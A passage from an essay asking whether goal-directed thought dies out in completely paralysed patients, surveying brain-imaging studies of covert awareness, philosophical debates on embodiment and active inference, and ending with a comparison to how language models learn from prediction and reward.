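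On Birbaumer's theory, she may have stopped trying to move because moving achieved nothing, like Taub's monkeys with the numb arm. But she did what the researchers asked in the scanner, so at most she had given up one kind of attempt. She may also have had damage that ordinary scans miss. In 2015 Davinia Fernández-Espejo, Stéphanie Rossit and Owen studied a different patient who responded only in the scanner, and found damaged fibres between the thalamus and the motor cortex. Some patients may also move without anyone noticing. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) describes a way to find such movements in the face.

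### Could the word "tennis" be enough?

The brains of vegetative patients can react to their own name, familiar faces and pain, but such reactions also occur without consciousness. Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on “Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State”*, suggested that the woman's brain had merely reacted to the last word of each instruction, which always named the thing to imagine. He proposed two tests. In the first, the researchers would say "Sharleen was playing tennis", which contains the word but asks for nothing. In the second, they would ask her to imagine visiting the rooms of her home after playing tennis. If she understood, her brain should show the pattern for home even though the sentence ends with "tennis".

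Nachev and Husain (2007), in a comment with the same title, made a more general objection. They argued that even if people who imagine tennis show a certain pattern of brain activity, researchers can't infer from the pattern that someone is imagining tennis unless they show that it can't occur any other way. They suggested comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis", since the second instruction contains all the words of the first.

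Owen and colleagues replied that the woman's activity had lasted the full 30 seconds, until they told her to rest. They also played a healthy volunteer sentences with the same key words but no instruction, and the volunteer's brain showed no such sustained activity. That result can't rule out that a damaged brain might react differently.

Nachev and Husain had already argued that the duration of the response can't show whether she made a decision, because the fMRI signal is so slow. But the response to a brief sound usually peaks after about five seconds and has largely faded after 20, so a momentary reaction to one word wouldn't produce a signal lasting half a minute. A word could still set off a longer chain of associations, the way a line from a song can keep going round in someone's head. The duration therefore makes a simple reflex unlikely but doesn't prove that she decided anything.

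They also objected to the word "decision", because the experiment gave the woman no way to show that she could choose. If her scan had shown no response, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, rather than that she had chosen not to cooperate.

### Answering questions

In a study published in 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues used the two imagery tasks to test 54 patients, 23 diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious. Five could change their brain activity on instruction, and all five had traumatic injuries. Four of the five had been diagnosed as vegetative, though further bedside tests found some sign of awareness in two of them.

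One of the five, a young man injured in a traffic accident five years earlier, then tried to answer questions. The researchers told him to imagine one activity for yes and the other for no. They asked, for example, whether his father's name was Alexander. The cue to begin was always the word "answer", so it could not have triggered the right pattern of brain activity by itself. He had to understand the question, recall the fact, remember which activity stood for his answer, and keep imagining it.

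He answered five of six questions correctly. On the sixth, his brain showed too little activity to read. Someone guessing would get five out of five right about 3 per cent of the time, or at least five out of six about 11 per cent of the time if the sixth question counts as a miss. But a patient who wasn't doing the task would usually show neither pattern of brain activity, so guessing is even less likely than these figures suggest. The same procedure gave the right answer to every question put to 16 healthy volunteers.

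Naci and Owen reported an even longer interval in 2013. They asked patients to answer questions by attending to the word "yes" or the word "no" in a stream of sounds. One man correctly answered more than one question this way after 12 years with a diagnosis of vegetative state.

As with Pistorius, the error-correction rule implies that years of failed attempts would have left these two men with little readiness to try, even at a slow learning rate. But nobody knows when either man became aware again. Extinction can begin only once a patient has intentions that fail, so the time since injury is an upper limit on how long it could have lasted. A man injured five years before his scan would have had only a month of failed attempts if he recovered awareness a month before it.

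### Following a film

In 2014 Naci and colleagues looked for thought in patients without asking them to imagine anything. Healthy volunteers watched eight minutes of an Alfred Hitchcock television episode in which a small boy plays with a loaded revolver he thinks is a toy. Activity in the frontal and parietal lobes rose and fell at the same moments in different viewers. It also tracked the suspense, as rated by other viewers, and the mental effort the episode demanded.

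Two unresponsive patients then watched the film. One patient's brain responded only to the sound. The other patient was a 34-year-old man who had been unresponsive for 16 years. His frontal and parietal activity closely followed that of the healthy viewers.

To feel the suspense, a viewer has to remember that the gun is loaded and understand that the boy doesn't know. If the man's brain activity meant the same as the volunteers', he was following a story after 16 years without any visible response. That would be strong evidence against the most extreme version of the hypothesis, in which thinking in general dies out. But Nachev and Husain's objection applies here too, because similar activity doesn't guarantee a similar experience. The film is also weaker evidence about intentions than the yes-or-no questions are. A viewer doesn't have to make anything happen, so a man could still enjoy a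 thriller after he had stopped wanting to ask for things.

### One patient in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Cognitive motor dissociation is their term for following instructions in brain activity but not in behaviour. Many researchers now prefer "covert awareness", which a panel of 96 experts chose in *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025). The 2024 study used data on 353 adults, which six centres collected between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and, within a week, an fMRI or EEG test with instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". About a third had both fMRI and EEG.

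Of 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded in the scanner or on the EEG. These were 28 of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state and 32 of the 101 in a minimally conscious state. The rate was 2 per cent at one centre and 45 per cent at another. Bodien and colleagues attribute such variation to differences in the centres' patients, tasks and methods of analysis.

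Three-quarters of the unresponsive patients showed no response in the tests, but this is weak evidence for the extinction hypothesis because the tests also missed most of the patients who could clearly form an intention. Of 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) passed the same kinds of test. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tests demand more memory, attention and persistence than squeezing a hand once does. They also set strict criteria to avoid false positives, which meant missing some real responses.

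The study offers a rough check on whether intentions fade with time. If they do, patients tested soon after the injury should pass more often than those tested later. Among the 241 unresponsive patients, 12 of the 72 tested within 28 days passed (17 per cent), compared with 48 of the 169 tested later (28 per cent). The median time since injury was 10.7 months for those who passed and 4.3 months for those who failed.

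Extinction predicts the opposite, but chance could just about explain the difference in pass rates. So could recovery, since injured brains often improve over the first months, or selection, since the patients tested later had survived that long and reached a specialist centre, often because a relative enrolled them. Extinction might be weakening some patients' intentions while recovery restores more of them in others. Researchers would need to test the same patients repeatedly over years to separate the two effects.

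Recent studies with near-infrared light concern much shorter periods. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) tested patients with a recent brain injury and found a response to movement commands in 8 of 23 who were clinically unresponsive. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026), a review, gives the figure as 7 of 50 in the largest command-following study with this method. The retracted 2017 study used the same kind of sensor, which picked up a response to instructions in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers in the intensive care study.

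### False positives

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, tested how often EEG methods detect a response to commands when no commands were given. They took patients' ordinary clinical recordings and analysed them as if someone had given commands at set times, so every positive result was false.

Seven of the ten methods gave false positives in at most 6.9 per cent of the first group of patients. The other three did so in 14 to 23 per cent, and the result was confirmed in 730 new patients. The same three also detected "responses" in 12 to 27 per cent of people in a coma a day after cardiac arrest. Repeating a test makes false positives more common. With one of the three methods, a rule for P300 tests that Guger's group published in 2018, 63 per cent of patients passed when any of seven runs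 could count as a success.

The paper is a preprint, and Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the methods from published descriptions. When they rebuilt two of the methods again from the same descriptions, the old and new versions often gave different results for the same recordings. Still, one of the three faulty methods is among those that Bodien and colleagues cite for their centres' EEG tests. Patients in that study who took both tests also had more chances to pass, and 46 per cent of them did, compared with 15 per cent of those who took only one.

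The estimate of how many patients are aware depends heavily on the rate of false positives. Suppose the tests detect 38 per cent of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, as they did with patients who followed them visibly. If 5 per cent of those who can't follow commands also pass, then about 60 per cent of the 241 patients could follow them. If 20 per cent pass by mistake, the figure drops to about 27 per cent. A 20 per cent rate is probably too high, since many patients had fMRI and most of the EEG methods had much lower false positive rates.

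None of this weakens the evidence from the man who answered Monti's questions, because a false alarm in an EEG program can't explain correct answers in an fMRI scanner. Gorenshtein and colleagues also note that a difference between imagery and rest may show only that the patient was engaged in the task, not that they were imagining a movement. This hardly matters for the extinction hypothesis, because a patient who makes some other kind of effort whenever asked, and stops when told to rest, still has an intention.

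### Acting on someone else's goal

*From detection to decision* (2026), a review of uncertainty in these diagnoses, takes a positive result as a sign that the patient may still understand commands, sustain attention and process information in a goal-directed way. That seems right, but the researcher supplies the goal. Some people with frontal brain damage wash, dress and eat when asked, but otherwise sit in a chair all day. They would pass Owen's test if they could do the imagery, and a patient whose own goals had died out might pass it too.

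Answering questions requires more than following instructions, because the patient has to select the answer, but someone else still decides what to talk about and when. None of these patients brought up a topic unprompted, as the German patient with the implant did with his bed and his visitors.

That man would quite possibly have failed a test that asked him to imagine playing tennis, since his imagined movements produced no consistent signal. A person in CLIS who shows no response to such a test may therefore still have a lot to communicate.

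The positive results are also hard to apply to ALS. Of the 60 patients who responded in Bodien's study, 39 had traumatic injuries, which often leave much of the brain working and can improve for years. Only 4 of the 45 unresponsive patients with brain damage from cardiac arrest or lack of oxygen passed. ALS keeps getting worse and attacks the motor system, which many of the imagery tasks rely on. A patient with ALS could fail the tasks because of that damage, which could also explain the failed BCI trainings. But an injured patient who answers questions after years without a visible response does show that a person can keep the ability to form intentions even when those intentions have no obvious effect, whatever the cause of the paralysis.

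## Whether a mind can predict without acting

Philosophers use locked-in syndrome to argue about whether thinking depends on bodily movement. A person who can't move but still remembers, reasons and plans seems to show that it doesn't. Birbaumer's hypothesis suggests that it does, since it implies that years without action could end part of a person's mental life.

Birbaumer's hypothesis is about goals rather than predictions. Hibbert (2016), in *LIS and BCIs*, quotes Kübler and Birbaumer's conclusion that "passive sensory information processing is intact in CLIS", even for complicated meanings. A patient might therefore still learn that footsteps in the corridor mean the nurse is coming, but no longer think of getting her attention. So in Birbaumer's view, a mind can predict without acting, at least in an adult who used to act.

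### Does a brain-computer interface extend the mind?

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think the body contributes to thinking as well as carrying out the brain's commands. Some go further and count tools as part of a person's thinking. On this view, called extended cognition, someone doing long division on paper thinks partly with the pencil and the written figures.

Fenton and Alpert (2008) apply this view to locked-in patients in *Extending Our View on Using BCIs for Locked-in Syndrome*. They start with an implant that restores a lost mental ability, such as memory. Once the implant works smoothly with the rest of the brain, it seems reasonable to count it as part of the person's memory. A notebook could do the same job from outside the skull, and they think it would be prejudice to count the implant but not the notebook.

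Fenton and Alpert conclude that paralysis changes the person as well as disabling the body. The person used to think and live in a "shared action space" with other people, and losing access to it makes the self smaller. A BCI can restore that access, and may change who the person is in the process. Fenton and Alpert use the idea that minds extend into tools as a "lens" to make certain effects of a BCI easier to see, but they don't claim to have proved it.

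The philosopher Sven Walter objected in 2010 that a BCI restores bodily abilities, not mental ones. On his view, the German patient with the implant was thinking both before and after the speller worked, and the speller only replaced his muscles. Miriam Kyselo disagreed, as Hibbert explains, because supporters of extended cognition already count some bodily processes as part of thinking, so calling a process bodily doesn't settle whether it is also mental. But in *Locked-in Syndrome and BCI* (2011), Kyselo argued that extended cognition can't explain how a BCI affects a patient's self, because it has no theory of what a self is.

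Another philosopher, Richard Heersmink, thought that a BCI could become part of a person's thinking only if the person trusted it and used it without having to think about it. The German patient's speller did not meet that standard, since he produced nothing intelligible on most days. Casey Harrell's speech implant comes much closer to meeting it.

This dispute has little bearing on whether goal-directed thought dies out. No theory about the status of the speller would explain why the German patient asked for a new bed unless he wanted one before he spelled the request.

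### Does perceiving require moving?

The sensorimotor approach makes a stronger claim about movement. Someone who looks at a mug sees only its front but experiences it as a solid object with a back. The philosopher Alva Noë argues that this is because they know how the view would change if they leaned over or turned the mug. Researchers call these links between movement and sensation sensorimotor contingencies.

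Kenneth Aizawa has used paralysis to argue against this approach. In *Consciousness* (2010) he raises it as a problem for Noë's claim that consciousness depends on the whole organism in action. In *Is perceiving bodily action?* (2019) he argues that research on paralysis strongly challenges the idea that perceiving is a bodily action. If it were, Scott Smith should have stopped perceiving when curare made his last muscle go limp, but he continued to perceive.

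A supporter of Noë can answer that Smith still knew how his sensations would change if he moved, even though he couldn't move. This answer depends on a distinction that Hibbert takes from the philosopher Larry Shapiro. The strict version of the sensorimotor approach requires that a person be able to move while perceiving, while the weaker version requires only that they were able to move in the past. Smith's report is strong evidence against the strict version but doesn't affect the weaker one, since he had been moving all his life until that afternoon.

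Hibbert thinks Kübler and Birbaumer hold the weaker version, because they expected a BCI skill learned before CLIS to prevent extinction. But every adult with CLIS has decades of past action to draw on, so the extinction hypothesis needs a version between Shapiro's two, in which past action supports thought for a while but further action is needed to sustain it.

Hibbert also points out that a researcher who fully accepted the sensorimotor explanation would have no reason to keep trying BCIs with patients already in CLIS. Yet Birbaumer's group kept trying, and also looked into attention and motivation. Hibbert recommends switching between theories in this way and suggests judging each one by whether it helps a particular piece of research. That is sensible advice for running a laboratory, and the German patient's first sentence came from this kind of persistence, but a family can't use it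 to find out whether the patient still wants anything.

### A living body that can't move

*Locked-in syndrome: a challenge for embodied cognitive science* (Kyselo and Di Paolo, 2015) argues that locked-in patients are a problem for both the sensorimotor approach and extended cognition. These approaches either can't explain how the patients think so well, or explain it by saying the body mattered only in the past. Kyselo and Di Paolo prefer enactivism, which holds that thinking is how a living creature makes sense of its surroundings in light of its needs. They argue that embodiment consists of forms of agency that remain when the muscles stop working.

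The idea of a self-maintaining system, which Di Paolo and Thompson trace to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, is central to enactivism. A cell, for example, makes the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals the cell needs to make more membrane. Enactivists hold that a creature that has to maintain itself this way has a point of view, because some things are good for it and others are bad.

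In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Evan Thompson distinguishes three levels at which bodily activity relates to mental life: self-regulation, the loop between sensing and moving, and interaction with other people. Complete paralysis breaks the loop between sensing and moving, but the patient may still hear and feel. Much of self-regulation continues, including heartbeat, digestion and hormones, although a ventilator handles breathing. Other people still wash, touch and talk to the patient, who can't reply. A patient with LIS who can blink has a much richer social life than a patient with CLIS, so Kyselo and Di Paolo's argument is more convincing for LIS.

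Kyselo gives other people an even larger role in *The body social*, which asks how bodily and social processes together make someone an individual self. Van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026) take up a similar theme in research with patients, arguing that BCI researchers focus too much on speed and accuracy and miss how much communication matters to a person's existence. A patient who can tease her brother again, even slowly and clumsily, may care more about that than about an extra word per minute.

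The enactivist answer can fit almost any patient. If a beating heart and a visiting family are enough to keep a mind embodied, no patient who is alive and thinking could count against the theory. Enactivists could make it testable by predicting what should go wrong when one of the levels weakens. They might predict, for example, that patients with fewer visitors lose the ability to use a BCI sooner. That prediction is close to Silvoni and colleagues' psychosocial version of the extinction hypothesis, and would be just as hard to test.

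Walter proposed a simpler test, which Hibbert quotes. Mental impairments in locked-in patients would support enactivism, and their absence would count against it, provided that the tests measure what enactivists mean by thinking. Fenton and Alpert describe two studies. In a survey of 44 locked-in people, 86 per cent reported good attention and 18.6 per cent reported memory problems. In the other study, researchers followed one man for two years after a stroke that had damaged only his pons. He processed information slowly and had trouble with mental arithmetic, verbal learning and dividing his attention.

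His difficulties could have come from being unable to move or directly from the stroke, since the pons connects with much of the rest of the brain. They were also too mild to support the strict view that thought requires movement, because he could still do sums, although badly.

In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) use the old thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat to defend the importance of the body. They argue that a vat that worked well enough would amount to a substitute body, so the thought experiment doesn't show that a brain could have experiences on its own.

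Part of a ventilated patient's life support already works like such a vat. But a brain may need a supply of oxygen without the supply being part of its thinking. Doing arithmetic also requires blood sugar, and few people would call the sugar part of the calculation. Kyselo and Di Paolo would have to show that the living body contributes more than this kind of support. Evidence from locked-in patients can't settle the question, because all of them have living bodies. *Locked-in syndrome: a challenge to standard accounts of selfhood and personhood* is also sceptical that the syndrome gives us good reason to revise our ideas about selves and persons.

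### Hohwy's boundary

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that the mind is inside the nervous system. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the error of its predictions. Suppose a patient hears steps in the corridor and expects the night nurse. The steps are heavier than hers, so the brain reduces the error by switching to a better guess, such as the doctor. The brain also has to estimate how reliable the input is. If the ventilator is noisy, the brain should give less weight to a small difference in the sound of the steps.

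In *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016), Hohwy argues that this kind of inference requires a boundary. The brain receives only signals from the senses and has to work out what caused them. Its evidence is on one side and the causes are hidden on the other. He describes the boundary with a notion from statistics called a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that screens off whatever lies inside it from whatever lies outside:

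p(inside | boundary, outside) = p(inside | boundary)

If we knew every signal now reaching the patient's nerves from the doctor's footsteps, also knowing the doctor's shoe size would not help us predict what the patient's brain will do next.

Hohwy draws the mind's boundary at the sense organs, including those that monitor the inside of the body, and at the places, mainly in the spinal cord, where commands to the muscles leave the nervous system. On this view, both the patient's stomach and the doctor are outside the patient's mind. The brain has to infer that the stomach is empty from the signals the stomach sends, much as it infers rain from a sound on the window.

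This makes thought in CLIS easy to explain. Commands to the muscles no longer have an effect, but signals still come in, so the brain can keep improving its predictions. Action still matters on Hohwy's view, because a creature that only adjusted its predictions would soon starve, however accurate they were. Patients in CLIS survive without acting because nurses and machines meet their bodily needs.

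Other researchers doubt that the mathematics supports such a firm boundary. We can also draw a Markov blanket around a single cell, a whole body, or a person and a notebook. Andy Clark, who helped develop predictive processing and the theory of extended cognition, argues that the blanket around a mind can move. Hohwy replies that the blanket that matters surrounds the system that keeps prediction error low over the long run. An enactivist can answer that this system is the whole living body, since a brain without a body lasts only minutes. In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues added that a Markov blanket is originally a feature of a statistical model, so researchers need a further argument before they can treat it as a real border in the world.

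Hohwy would expect an awake patient with a healthy brain to go on thinking, and so would Kyselo and Di Paolo. The two sides disagree about whether to count the patient's heart and lungs as part of the mind, and no BCI result could settle that. The cases bear more directly on what happens to a predicting brain whose actions have no effect.

### Extinction in an agent that predicts

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, extends predictive processing to action. The brain can remove a prediction error by changing the prediction or by changing the world so that the prediction comes true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the feeling matches. This account is close to ideomotor theory. In a completely paralysed patient the feeling never comes, so the brain has to give up the prediction or discount the evidence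 against it.

For longer plans, an active inference agent compares possible courses of action, called policies. It gives each policy a score G, the expected free energy, which is lower when the agent expects better outcomes. G also falls when a policy promises useful information, so the agent sometimes tries something just to see what happens. The agent then chooses each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−G):

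P(policy) = exp(−G) / the sum of exp(−G) over all policies

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured G in a paralysed patient. Suppose a woman who is uncomfortable can either try to signal or wait. At first she is sure that signalling will bring a nurse, so signalling has a G of 1, while waiting has a G of 3. Exp(−1) is 0.37 and exp(−3) is 0.05, so the probability that she tries to signal is 0.37/0.42, or 0.88.

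Suppose her attempts fail and she becomes less confident that signalling works. Let q be the probability she assigns to a nurse coming if she signals. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore the value of information and set G for signalling at 3 − 2q.

| Her belief that signalling works (q) | G for signalling | G for waiting | Probability of signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.88 |
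| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |

Once she has learned that both policies lead to the same outcome, she chooses each with a probability of 0.5. This is a formal counterpart of extinction, because her choice no longer depends on what she wants. Under the error-correction rule, by contrast, her readiness to try would fall towards zero. To make her stop trying here, we have to add a penalty for effort. If trying to signal raises G by 1, the probability that she tries falls to 0.27.

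Her wish for a nurse doesn't change in this example. She has learned something about what her actions do, which is represented separately in the model from what she prefers. So even an agent that has completely given up on signalling would be pleased if a nurse came in. To conclude that the patient has no goals, Birbaumer would need a further mechanism that weakens the preferences themselves.

In the model, two very different patients can also look alike. Researchers often multiply G by a number representing the agent's confidence in its plans, which Friston and colleagues have linked to dopamine. Suppose a second woman still believes that signalling works perfectly (G of 1 against 3), but brain disease has reduced her confidence from 1 to 0.1. Her probability of signalling is 0.55, the same as for a healthy woman who thinks that signalling works one time in ten. An observer who counted attempts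 couldn't tell the two apart, though the difference would matter a great deal for treatment. A working BCI should help the healthy woman quickly by giving her evidence that trying works, which the other woman already believes.

New equipment could help the healthy woman even before it first works. She doesn't yet know whether her thoughts can move the tone, so trying would give her information. If the value of that information lowers G for trying from 3 to 2.5, the probability that she tries rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Extinguished responses tend to return in new surroundings, and the value of information may be one reason.

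As with the error-correction rule, goal-directed thought doesn't die out here if an inner act still makes a difference. Suppose the woman can either recall a holiday in Portugal or listen to the ventilator. If recalling the holiday comforts her, its G might still be 1, compared with 3 for listening, and she'll choose it with a probability of 0.88 however many nurses have ignored her. Attention works the same way, because listening to the radio instead of the conversation by the door changes what she hears without any movement. In 2021 Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues built an active inference model in which shifting attention is a policy. Okahara's patient answered questions by attending to a light, so such an act can even have outside effects.

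Goal-directed thought would die out entirely in a person with complete locked-in syndrome only if remembering, imagining and attending all stopped making any difference to how the person felt or what they knew. Severe dementia might have that effect, but there is no obvious reason to expect it from paralysis alone.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, imaginary intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they hope for sunshine and are disappointed by rain. But they can't behave in any way, and they aren't disposed to try.

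Strawson argues against the view that mental states are tied by definition to behaviour. On one version, wanting a drink is partly being disposed to get one if you can. If the Weather Watchers are possible, a creature can want sunshine without being disposed to do anything about it, so the definition is wrong.

A defender of the definition can ask what makes a Weather Watcher's state a hope for rain rather than a fear of it. With people, we can usually tell from what they do. A farmer who hopes for rain, for example, puts out barrels. Strawson can reply that the Watcher would be glad if it rained. But a creature that is glad of rain will presumably also look for signs of it, keep thinking about a dark cloud, and feel better as the cloud gets closer. Those are dispositions too, although nobody could see them from outside. If Strawson takes them away as well, it is hard to say how the hope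 differs from a pleasant feeling that happens to come with the rain.

The reply seems right to me about inner dispositions, but it leaves most of Strawson's view intact. Wanting something may require a tendency to think and attend in certain ways, but his example makes it plausible that wanting doesn't require a tendency to move. This matches the active inference example, where the woman's outward policies became pointless but her inner ones did not.

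Patients in CLIS are less strange than the Weather Watchers, because paralysis blocks their dispositions without necessarily removing them. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when someone drops the box. The German patient was disposed to ask for a new bed for as long as he wanted one, and he did ask once the implant made it possible.

The example doesn't show whether creatures like the Weather Watchers could exist. A large brain would be unlikely to evolve in an animal that couldn't use it. A sea squirt swims as a larva, then attaches itself to a rock and breaks down much of its nervous system, building a simpler one for its adult life. This suggests that a brain uses too much energy to be worth keeping when an animal has little to do, although the sea squirt's change follows a fixed developmental programme and isn't a form of extinction.

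Weather Watchers would also have trouble learning what causes what. If there were a barometer near them, they would soon notice that its needle drops before a storm and could predict storms from it very well. But they could never push the needle back up to see whether that kept the storm away. They would have to wait for something else, such as a bird, to knock the needle and then watch the sky. Prediction therefore needs less action than learning about causes does. An adult who becomes completely paralysed has already learned about many causes by acting and can go on using that knowledge.

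### Losing action and never having it

An adult with ALS who keeps thinking in complete locked-in syndrome shows that a mind can survive the loss of action. To learn whether a mind could also develop without action, we need evidence from animals or people whose early experience lacked it.

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens and raised most of them in the dark for their first two or three months. Then, for three hours a day, they put each pair in a kind of carousel inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness while the other sat in a small gondola, which levers and chains moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both therefore saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw by moving.

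After about ten days on average, the active kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, as kittens normally do, but the passive ones didn't. Held and Hein also put both groups on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below it on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones chose between the sides more or less at random.

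The passive kittens' pupils reacted normally and their eyes followed moving objects, but they couldn't use vision to guide their bodies. The normal responses count against citing the experiment, as people sometimes do, as proof that animals have to act in order to see. Nobody tested whether the kittens could predict what they would see next. They could also move around their dark cages between sessions, so they lacked the link between walking and seeing rather than movement itself.

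The passive kittens passed the tests after Held and Hein let them run around in the light for two days. If a patient in CLIS recovered as quickly, a few days of good feedback might be enough. But unlike a man who has had ALS for ten years, the kittens were healthy and had most of their lives ahead of them.

Richard Walk and colleagues later questioned whether movement was the important difference. They suspected that a kitten with nothing to do in a gondola stopped paying attention. When they held kittens still but gave them toy cars to watch, the kittens learned to avoid the deep side of the cliff. If the gondola kittens lacked attention rather than movement, the result fits the active inference example well, because a kitten that follows a toy car with its eyes is still choosing what to look at.

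Children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) are the closest human comparison. This inherited disease kills motor neurons in the spinal cord but usually does much less harm to the brain than ALS can. Without treatment, children with type 2 can sit but never learn to walk. Those with type 1, the more severe form, are very weak from their first months and can't sit up. They usually need a ventilator to survive past age two unless they get one of the drugs introduced since 2016.

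In 2002 Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported that young children with spinal muscular atrophy type 2 were, if anything, ahead of other children in their early language. If learning to talk depended on walking up to things and picking them up, these children should have been behind. This is good evidence that children don't need to walk to learn to talk. It doesn't show that they could learn to talk without acting at all, because these children could use their hands, point at things and talk.

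The evidence from type 1 is less encouraging. In 2017 Graziela Polido and colleagues used an eye-tracker to give a picture-matching task to 12 children with type 1, who made more mistakes and took longer than healthy children. Their lack of movement may have slowed their learning. But they had also spent much of their lives in intensive care or at home on a ventilator, with little schooling and few ways to answer a question, and any of this could explain the difference.

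Even these children could act on the people around them. A baby who can move only her eyes can look at a toy until her father brings it closer. She learns that looking has an effect, and he finds out what she likes. If she could not move her eyes either, she would be much closer to a Weather Watcher than any patient with ALS is. Her parents would also have no way to find out what she had learned, so they might not be able to tell whether her mind had developed normally without action or had hardly developed at all.

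## Language models as predictors without a body

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next token of a text, which may be a word or only part of one. It starts out with no body and no way to affect the text it learns from, so it seems like an extreme version of a patient who can hear but not act. If goals depend on consequences, as Birbaumer believes, such a system should start with no goals. But developers then train most models on the consequences of what the models write. Nobody knows the learning rule of a paralysed person's brain, but engineers know a model's exactly, so what would happen to a model if those consequences stopped is partly a mathematical question.

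### From prediction to consequences

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, which consists only of prediction. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The nurse opened the door". Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The computer then calculates an error, called the loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

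The loss is 0.51 if the model gave "door" a probability of 0.6, and 2.30 if it gave "door" a probability of 0.1. The computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "door" more likely next time. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

The next word is "door" whatever the model predicts. Pretraining therefore has no contingency, and it resembles classical conditioning more than operant conditioning.

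Reward training adds consequences that depend on what the model writes. Developers score the model's complete answers and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Tools also give the output effects outside the conversation. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text. By 2026 companies were selling language models as agents that search the web, run code and edit files over many steps. "Passive predictor" fairly describes a model during pretraining, but not an agent that edits a file, runs the program and uses the error message to edit the file again.

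### The dispute over passive AI

In 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo, Andy Clark, Karl Friston and two colleagues used the term "passive AI" for systems that learn from data without acting. They argued that living things learn their models of the world by acting in it, which gives their knowledge a grounding that text predictors lack.

Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, uses his cat to illustrate how acting helps distinguish causation from correlation. He often sees the cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other. When he treads on the cat's tail, he causes the wailing and scratching that follow. A text predictor gets only "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of such actions. Clark compares it to someone who has the records of all previous experiments but can't run a new one.

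Those records would still have helped Strawson's Weather Watchers, who couldn't test whether the barometer causes storms but could have read about someone else's test. A passive learner can therefore learn about causes from other people's actions, but it can't answer a question nobody has tried to answer or check which of two conflicting reports is right.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, had already replied to an early version of the argument. They see the difference between language models and living things as mostly a matter of degree. In active inference, a model's outputs count as its actions. People carry out a chatbot's plans or publish its text online, and some of the effects show up in the training data for later models. But developers trained a new generation only about once a year, so a model mostly couldn't perceive the effects of its outputs. Kulveit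 and colleagues expected commercial pressure to speed up this loop, and they predicted that faster feedback would make models more self-aware. They compare such a model to a person whose only sensory input is the video from dozens of security cameras. This person could find themselves on the screens by looking for their own hair colour, or by waving a hand and watching for the movement.

The slow loop is a poor substitute for learning from consequences. If a model's text ends up in next year's training data, the consequence reaches a different network. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and say successive models would have to be similar enough to count as the same agent. Even then, ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for making the world easier to predict, because the calculation treats the training text as fixed. Reward training has neither problem, since it changes the same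 network that produced the answer.

Pezzulo's group has since moved a little closer to this view. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) describe a digital sports coach that could learn which advice helps athletes by giving advice and predicting their performance. The coach would have no body, so they evidently think interactive learning doesn't require one. They also leave open the possibility that a large and varied enough dataset could make agency unnecessary. But they write that developers train current systems almost exclusively by passive methods and that these systems "have no intentions". The claim about training is reasonable if we count words of training text. But the word count is a weaker guide to how a model behaves, because a comparatively short period of reward training can greatly change what the model does with what it learned.

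The two sides still differ over whether anything matters to the system. Clark points out that many human predictions concern the body, and some matter because survival depends on them. For example, people get thirsty early enough to drink before dehydration becomes dangerous. With a faster loop, a language model's outputs would have consequences for it, but it would still have no needs. Birbaumer's argument is about consequences, though, and a reward-trained agent has the kind of contingency that he thinks goals require.

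### When the rewards stop

Conversations don't change the weights of most deployed models, so extinction in the usual sense can't occur. But if a search tool returns an error ten times, the model may stop calling it for the rest of the conversation, because the errors are part of the text from which it predicts what to write next. In a new conversation without those errors, it will call the tool as readily as before. Similarly, a rat that has stopped pressing a lever in one box may start again in a different box, but the rat still has some memory of the failures.

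If training continues, the outcome depends on the learning rule. Suppose a system can either signal or wait, and signals with probability p. An adjustable number θ determines p, so that a higher θ makes signalling more likely:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

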